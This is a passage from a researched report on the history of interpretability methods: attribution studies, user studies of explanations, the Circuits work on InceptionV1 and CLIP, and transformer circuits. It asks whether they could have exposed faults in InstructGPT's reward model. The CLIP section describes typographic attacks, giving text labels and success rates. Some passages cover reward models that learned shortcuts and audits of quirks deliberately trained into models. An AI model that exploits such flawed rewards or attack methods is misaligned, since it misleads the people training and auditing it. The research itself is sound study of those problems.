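| Strong penalty | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty cut false positives by more than half and lowered F1 by less than the variation between training runs. Deleting the names reduced false positives about as much, but more hate speech went undetected.

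Both teams judged success by the classifier's errors, not by its attributions. If training had only hidden the reliance on group names from the attributions, the classifier would still have flagged the news articles. This makes the results more convincing than a high score from a probe used in training. But both teams knew in advance which words to penalize, and no such list exists for most faults in a reward model.

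### Attribution on systems trained with rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied saliency methods to reward models in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). To their knowledge, they were the first to use neural-network interpretability on reward functions. Their models scored images from simple games and learned from each game's true reward, which is a cleaner signal than human judgments.

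In one game, an agent moves across a grid to a goal block in one of two corners and earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The gradients showed that the learned reward depended on the picture after each move and hardly at all on the picture before it. A correct rule would need the earlier picture, which shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. They tested this with handmade pictures. With the goal block deleted, the model gave a reward near 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goal blocks, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one of them.

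In the Atari game Seaquest, blurring parts of the screen showed that the reward model mostly used the score display. Removing the display made the model's output noisy, but an agent trained on that noisy reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. Saliency found real faults in the reward models but could not predict whether those faults would affect the agents.

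Different reward functions can lead to the same behavior. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore proposed converting a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before examining it. OpenAI's reward model has a similar ambiguity. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A saliency map of the score could therefore highlight words in the prompt that have no influence on which response scores higher.

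In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent trained with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it jumps over hazards to reach a coin. They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer to find what affected the agent's value function, its running estimate of the chance of success. This let them explain individual errors, such as a frame in which the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

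To test their account, they edited the weights to block the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards barely changed. The original agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. The team also found attributions with unexpected signs. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a network can raise its estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, and reach the same total.

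Hilton later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as did John Schulman and Alex Ray, whom the CoinRun article acknowledges for discussions. OpenAI's RLHF researchers therefore had direct experience using attribution on a system trained by reinforcement learning.

### Could OpenAI have done this to its reward model?

Computing power would not have been an obstacle. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one gradient for a 1,000-token text takes about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations in a 6-billion-parameter model. Running integrated gradients on 10,000 such texts with 50 points each would have taken about 0.2 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for PPO-ptx. Liu and Avci's penalty slowed training thirtyfold. Even with that slowdown, training the reward model would have taken less than 4 petaflop/s-days, assuming one pass through nine 1,000-token responses for every prompt.

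The most promising use was choosing data. An engineer could have collected the comparisons in which the reward model disagreed with labelers, ranked the words in each overrated response by gradient length, and looked for words that often ranked high. If "270" had ranked high in the answer about electors, the engineer could have replaced it with "538" and compared the scores. Attribution would have saved time by suggesting which of several hundred words to replace.

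This approach would have worked best for faults tied to particular words, such as a stock phrase or the name of an official website. Engineers could have addressed these by collecting new comparisons or adding a penalty like that of Kennedy and colleagues. The approach was less suited to the faults that researchers most often suspected, such as rewarding hedging or a confident tone, because these qualities are spread across a whole response. The faithfulness tests had not covered such faults either.

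OpenAI would also have needed to test whether correcting the reward changed the assistant. With little compute, it could have trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compared the results. All the necessary methods existed before January 2022, although the best evidence on which one to use had only just appeared. Anthropic had that evidence before it trained Claude, but it retrained weekly, so it had less time to check words by hand.

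### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, much of the research on attribution for language models had moved from input words to the network's internal parts. That March, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which break a model's computation into learned features and estimate how much each one contributed to an output.

Users with access to a current model's weights can still run word-level attribution, but they must still choose a baseline and a foil. There is also more output to explain, because many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The words that best explain an answer may be in that reasoning rather than in the prompt, and explaining those words requires further attributions.

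## Studies of users: whether explanations helped people find faults

Even a faithful explanation improves a training pipeline only if it helps the people who read it make better decisions. An engineer could have ranked the words in every response that OpenAI's reward model overrated by their influence on its score, and still have drawn the wrong conclusion. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams tested whether explanations improved people's decisions, mostly using attribution methods or similar ones.

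The user studies gave people three tasks: predicting a model's output on a new input, deciding whether to accept a particular answer, and finding a fault they hadn't been told about. An RLHF team mainly needed help with the third. Engineers could learn how InstructGPT would respond to a prompt by running it, and labelers were already judging individual responses, but nobody had a list of the reward model's mistakes.

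### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to words or values, and Anchor listed a few of them that were enough to keep the prediction the same. The prototype method showed a similar known case. The decision-boundary method showed small edits that would reverse the prediction. The fifth combined the other four.

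In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behavior and predicted its outputs on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the new output after some words or values in the input changed, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

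The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. It splits the same 2,166 responses first by type of data and then by type of test. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
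| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. No method clearly helped with text, although the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For LIME on film reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

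In one item, Anchor attributed a positive prediction to the word "bittersweet". The counterfactual version replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and did not indicate to students that the prediction would become negative.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the students would answer correctly, so a laboratory could not have learned whether a tool worked by asking its engineers whether they liked it. The combined explanations were among the most highly rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

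### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

Many earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but in those studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, for instance, people working alone were right 51% of the time and people working with the AI were right 75% of the time, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

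Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. (This is Gagan Bansal, not Hase's coauthor Mohit Bansal.) They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. The crowdworkers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and it was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

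All assisted participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a passage chosen by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

People judging beer reviews were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence score. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer, they were 88% accurate, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a researcher were no better than LIME's, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

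On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. The exception was book reviews, where people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes, and explanations made them about 5% more accurate on those items.

This would have been a serious problem in RLHF, because the comparisons that can correct a reward model are the ones in which labelers disagree with it. If OpenAI had shown labelers which response the reward model preferred, with the supporting words highlighted, they might have agreed with it more often, even when it was wrong. OpenAI's written criticisms did help people find flaws in summaries, perhaps partly because they described problems in a response instead of supporting a recommendation.

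### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. In one case they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children in one age group, so the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of age. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check that a network had learned its cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes:

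$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{\text{with cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the class the network assigns to image *x*, and *j* is the class paired with the cue in training. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A normal network scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score on which identical images get 1. On X-rays with the hospital tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 and those of the normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a network relied on it. For the blurred background, the faulty network's maps scored only 0.21.

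Next, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of these kinds of explanation, or only the predictions:

- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image
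- TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example images
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
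| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought to define, so it is poorly suited to finding a fault that nobody suspects. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral and gives little reason to stop a release. The ranking of training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so it did not help people tell the two models apart.

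*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a more optimistic response also published in 2022, proposes a common way to score different explanation methods on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

An engineer who inspected a reward model without suspecting a specific fault would have been in the same position as the participants who got no warning. Bastings and colleagues, by contrast, knew which tokens a good method should rank first, because they had planted them in the film reviews. A reward model's preference for a confident tone might also be more like the blurred background than the hospital tag, because it has no single location for a map to highlight.

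### Data scientists and engineers at work

Professionals also missed faults. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Each participant used either SHAP or a simpler type of model whose workings can be plotted directly. The researchers had built in six common problems and asked questions that pointed toward them.

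On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six faults. Ten of the 11 saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were duplicate categories. The researchers had also changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the plots. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nonetheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

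In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favorably for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

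For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations, including about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. In organizations that had deployed explanations, the most common users were engineers checking and debugging their own models, and the most common method was feature attribution.

Some of these engineers did find faults. At a company that analyzed video of drivers' faces, heat maps showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. At another company, a team testing a text classifier used gradients to rank the words in a post, then changed the top-ranked words to see how few edits would change the classification. OpenAI could have used the same procedure on its reward model.

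The cheek detector was an easy case because the engineers knew which part of the image it should use. Their company had more trouble finding patterns across many videos, since it could not usefully combine heat maps from 100 million frames. Word scores are easier to combine because the same word recurs in many responses. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organizations generally judged explanations by experts' intuitions, which favors explanations that look sensible, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

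None of these studies tested a reward model or a generative assistant. The controlled experiments used small classifiers, and many participants were students or crowdworkers with little time. People in the review experiments spent 13 minutes on average. An RLHF engineer could have spent days on a model she knew well, but she would have been reading responses of several hundred words with no planted fault to find. The results give reason to doubt that explanations alone would have exposed a reward model's unknown faults, but they do not show that a specialist would have failed.

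### The same question for language models in 2026

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) adapted the counterfactual test to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one. The explanations were GPT-4's own written reasons for its answers, not readings of its activations. With them, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

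When language models made the predictions instead, the gains were much larger, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Tests that use models in place of people may therefore overstate how much an explanation helps people. The same caveat applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which reports that self-explanations help predict behavior but uses models as the predictors.

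Studies of people using tools to inspect the inside of a language model remain limited. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a user study of one such tool, but the study collected only subjective ratings from short sessions. Hase and Bansal's results suggest that such ratings are poor predictors of usefulness.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three newer tools with AI agents as the users. They began with unexpected behavior that occurred naturally. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

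Another agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. It could read the conversation and query one of three tools. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features with short descriptions, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in prose, and activation oracles answer questions about them. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, and this held for agents from three companies.

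These tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked an agent to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out because it adds content to the activations that is not in the prompt. A natural fault usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behavior but almost never the connection between them. The connection was explicit in the output of natural-language autoencoders for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

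The investigator found its evidence by editing prompts and rerunning the model, which cost about $1 to $2 per case. OpenAI's deletion test on its moderation classifier used the same approach in 2022. Neither method required access to the network's activations.

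## Reverse engineering of image networks

Probes can show that a network encodes a property, and attribution scores can show that a word affects its output, but neither method shows how the weights compute the property or the effect. While OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, other researchers at the company were working out such computations in detail in image networks.

In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing "Circuits", a series of short articles, most of them by Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. The articles mainly examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image.

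### Three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, began the series in March 2020 with three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and people can understand it.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

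"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" labeled its three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

"Zoom In" supported its claims about features and circuits with detailed examples from one network. The examples showed that people can understand some neurons and read some weights. The paper's view that this is typical remained a conjecture, based on "thousands of hours" of studying neurons. "Zoom In" also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called its evidence for this "anecdotal". It reported a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, without systematically comparing the circuits behind them. If networks did not share features and circuits, a laboratory would have to start its analysis again with every model it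 pretrained.

### The evidence for curve detectors

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose these neurons as a test case that might persuade skeptics. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for eyes or faces, and curves fall in between. The team did its most detailed work on neuron 379.

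They used feature visualization, a technique that dates from 2009. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels *x* in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation *a*:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

If an image had two pixels and the activation was 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, a step with η = 0.1 would add 0.2 to the first pixel and subtract 0.1 from the second. The final image shows what excites the neuron, because the procedure added everything in it to increase the activation. For neuron 379 the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Photographs are more ambiguous, since many of those that most excited the neuron showed clocks, and it could have been a clock detector.

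An image built to excite a neuron as much as possible may not represent its everyday behavior. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. Images with curves produced the strongest activations. But the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, so the team weighted each activation level by how often it occurred:

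$$\text{contribution}(a) = a\,p(a)$$

If a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases and 100 in 1%, the weak activations contribute 0.9 to its average activation and the strong ones 1.0. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. However, they found those curves by visualizing the network's own activations, so this was not an independent check.

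Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. Some raised the neurons' activation to 24 standard deviations above the average, and changing the color or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, but it grew as the researchers rounded the corners. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

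The team then rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's response against the angle to produce a graph called a tuning curve. As one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose, and together the ten neurons covered most orientations.

### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

Before a threshold sets negative values to zero, a neuron in this network computes a weighted sum of activations *h* from the layer before:

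$$z = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Each product *w_i h_i* is exactly one earlier neuron's contribution, so this step avoids the disputes over baselines that affect word attribution. The products showed that the neuron responded to the curves in the photographs, not to objects such as clocks.

A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to a detector in layer 3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the shape of the curve. When they have opposite orientations, the weights are negative. The 3b neuron therefore adds up short pieces of curve that line up and subtracts pieces that bend the wrong way.

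Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building a replacement circuit with weights set by hand instead of by training. Its neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the originals did, over a range of sizes and orientations. Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that the replacement had hundreds of neurons in five layers and that a small Python program had filled in the weights. This is a much stricter test than looking for a pattern in a neuron's top examples, because setting every weight requires a precise account. Olah also said that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from another circuit, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

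The researchers had expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but it took them months. The whole circuit had about 50,000 weights, roughly 1% of the network, and in 2021 it was the largest anyone had reverse engineered.

### How much of the network did this explain?

The team had chosen a favorable case, since curves are easy to draw and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, but some of their tests took much more effort for such complex features.

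Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80% of the neurons in the early layers. This count rests on the researchers' own judgment and does not measure how much of the classifier's accuracy those neurons account for.

Many of the remaining neurons had several unrelated meanings. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations contained both whiskers and shiny metal, so it was not responding to a shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues suspected superposition was the cause. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

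Neurons that respond to several unrelated things would be a serious problem in a safety audit. In a 2021 call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead ran for the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah imagined a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. An auditor would probably call that bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron instead excited a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the auditor could not tell whether the connection showed bias.

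Even the account of the curve detectors was incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layer and found curve features at orientations that the ten neurons did not cover.

### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One part turns an image into a vector, and a transformer does the same for a caption. Training gives matching pairs high scores. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in the image part that respond to a subject in several forms. One fired for photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and for an image of the word "spider". Another fired for the color yellow and for the written words "banana" and "lemon".

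These examples were hand-picked too, but Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), found several meanings in 18%, and could not interpret the other 6%. For a few neurons, they labeled hundreds of images without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated the "Donald Trump" neuron by over 30 standard deviations were related to him.

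Because these neurons respond to writing, a written label can mislead the model. When the researchers attached a note with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. To measure how often such attacks work, they printed text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with linear probes on CLIP's activations. The text changed 7% to 8% of the pixels.

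| False category | Text added | How the team found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying short category names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

This was a real fault in a current model, and studying its neurons helped expose it. But the article's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Studying the neurons then led the team to text that would have been hard to guess, such as dollar signs, which came from a neuron that responded to both piggy banks and prices. Anyone who suspected the fault could confirm it with a pen and paper.

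The neurons also revealed associations that nobody had been looking for. CLIP's score for an image and a caption is roughly:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^T\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

For a fixed caption, *W x*_text gives a weight for every image neuron. The caption "I feel pressured" put weight on a neuron for Asian culture, and "I feel accepted" put weight on one for LGBT symbols. To check the method, the researchers raised the activation of each caption's top neuron on a blank image and confirmed that the caption's score increased. They did not measure how often these associations led to biased results in use.

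Olah cited these findings in his 2021 call for proposals as evidence that reverse engineering can reveal unexpected problems. He expected testing to catch known problems and hoped human feedback would fix them. He wanted interpretability to find the problems nobody had thought to test for. InstructGPT's hedging and its acceptance of false premises were known problems, visible in its answers. By this reasoning, circuits research would have been more useful for auditing a finished assistant than for correcting the faults OpenAI had already found.

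### What did not carry over to text

Several of the tests depended on properties of images that text lacks.

| Method | What it relied on | Closest option for text in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Pixels can change by tiny amounts | Searching through strings of tokens |
| Drawn stimuli | A curve has a measurable size and angle | Sentences built from templates |
| Tuning curves | A rotated photograph is still a photograph | No general equivalent |
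| Top examples | People can compare many images at a glance | Reading many passages |
| Reading weights | The same weights link two neurons for every image | Reading MLP weights, though attention varies with the input |

Goh and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to search for the string that best matched each image neuron. For the "shocked" neuron, one result was "omg! ftheshockedcofphie". The theme is recognizable, but the researchers selected such results from 28 attempts, and a user would not write this string.

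Image networks contain many rotated copies of the same feature. Someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the rest, which can make the circuits in early layers up to 50 times simpler. In 2021 Olah listed as an open question whether language models can be simplified in a similar way.

OpenAI's reward model had 120,000 times as many weights as the curve circuit, and GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many. In an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called scale "the main downside of circuits". He was still optimistic, partly because larger models might be easier to understand in some ways, and because society might pay for a great deal of human labor if the stakes were high enough.

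OpenAI had the resources to take a quick look at every MLP neuron in GPT-3. There are about 4.7 million of them, so at one minute each, 40 contractors could have covered them in about a year. But a minute is enough to look at a page of images and probably not enough to read ten passages of text. Any patterns the contractors found might also have been illusions, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for BERT.

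A smaller project on the reward model would have been more realistic. The reward model's last step is linear, much like CLIP's score for a fixed caption, so an engineer could have estimated how much each neuron in the last MLP layer added to the score. A model of that size has about 16,000 such neurons. She could have spent a few weeks reading the top examples for the 500 neurons with the largest effects, and then rewritten responses to test any suspicious pattern, such as a neuron that fired for confident phrasing.

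OpenAI had the necessary methods by March 2021, and it had people who knew of this research. The acknowledgments in *Zoom In* include Jacob Hilton and Ryan Lowe, who both later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. But OpenAI lacked evidence that neurons in a large text model would be as interpretable as CLIP's. Some evidence came later in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), which reports neurons in a text transformer that respond to the content of images, and shows that changing their activations can remove concepts from the captions the model writes.

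## Reverse engineering of small transformers

At Anthropic, Chris Olah and a new team set out to reverse engineer language models, as the Circuits articles had done for an image network. They made little progress with the neurons in MLP layers, so they trained transformers without MLP layers and studied how the attention heads worked together. These models had at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. Elhage and colleagues published the results in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on 22 December 2021, five weeks before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API.

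### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, and its output from values. These vectors are only intermediate steps, so Elhage and colleagues combined the matrices that produce them:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The matrices *W_Q*, *W_K* and *W_V* turn a vector from the residual stream into a query, a key and a value, and *W_O* maps the value back into the stream. The head's output at position *i* is then:

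$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j\big)$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The OV circuit determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a given position. If a researcher records the attention weights *A* and holds them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is linear, so its output is a sum of separate contributions. (The analysis leaves out biases and treats layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, as a detail.)

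### Reading predictions from the weights

A transformer with no layers turns each token into a vector and immediately turns that vector into scores for the next token:

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i$$

Here *t_i* is a list with a 1 for the token at position *i* and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. This model cannot use earlier tokens, so at best it learns which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

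Adding one layer of attention heads gives a product of three steps: embedding, attention and unembedding. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out this product to get one term for each route from an input token to the output, a technique they called path expansion:

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\,t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which again holds two-token statistics. The other terms each involve three tokens: an earlier token A, the current token B and a possible next token C. The QK circuit determines how strongly B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how much attending to A raises the score of C. The team called these patterns skip-trigrams and wrote them as A … B C.

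Suppose that a text contains "keep" and ends with "in" or "at". In both cases a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5. Its OV circuit would add 4 points each to "mind" and "bay" at full attention, so here it adds 2. The direct path favors "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". With these invented numbers, and ignoring the head's attention to other words, the scores are:

| Text so far | Next word | Direct path | Path through the head | Total |
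|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| keep … in | bay | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| keep … at | mind | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| keep … at | bay | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model assigns a higher probability to the right phrase both times. But the head has also made "keep in bay" about seven times more likely, relative to words whose scores it left unchanged. This is unavoidable because the head's QK circuit combines only "keep" with "in" and its OV circuit combines only "keep" with "mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models by looking for large entries in the multiplied-out matrices. This was an early example of explaining a language model's mistakes from its weights, although the team did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's predictions.

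Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to. The team tested for this using the eigenvalues of the OV matrix. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The team warned that the test is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

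Even this simple model is too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has 2.5 billion entries. The tables alone also do not determine a skip-trigram's effect in a particular text, because attention weights add up to one. A strong match elsewhere takes attention away from "keep" and weakens its effect on "mind". A one-layer model can use this competition to compute things that a list of independent skip-trigrams could not.

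### How two heads continue a pattern

In a two-layer model, a head can read what a head in the layer below has written to the residual stream and use it in its queries, keys or values. The two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely did this mainly through the keys, forming what they called induction heads. These heads continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text, so after [A][B] … [A] they predict [B].

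The mechanism needs a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends one position back and copies that token's information forward. The stream at each position then holds information about both the current token and the one before it. The induction head, in the second layer, compares its current token with the copied information. Its attention score for position *j* includes this term:

$$t_i^T\,\big(W_E^T\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}$$

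If the matrix in brackets has large values where a token meets itself, the score is high wherever the token before position *j* is the same as the current token. Take the text "blue fox ran, blue", and suppose that a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Score for the final "blue" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
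| 2 | fox | blue | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | ran | fox | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | , | ran | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | blue | , | 0 | 0.7% |

The induction head attends to "fox", and its OV circuit raises the score of "fox" as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier head to copy information about the preceding token into each position.

The team tested the account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow each other are useless on such sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Their matching and copying matrices also had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the mechanism requires. The team later found a bug in the software behind one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the circuit was more complex than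 first described.

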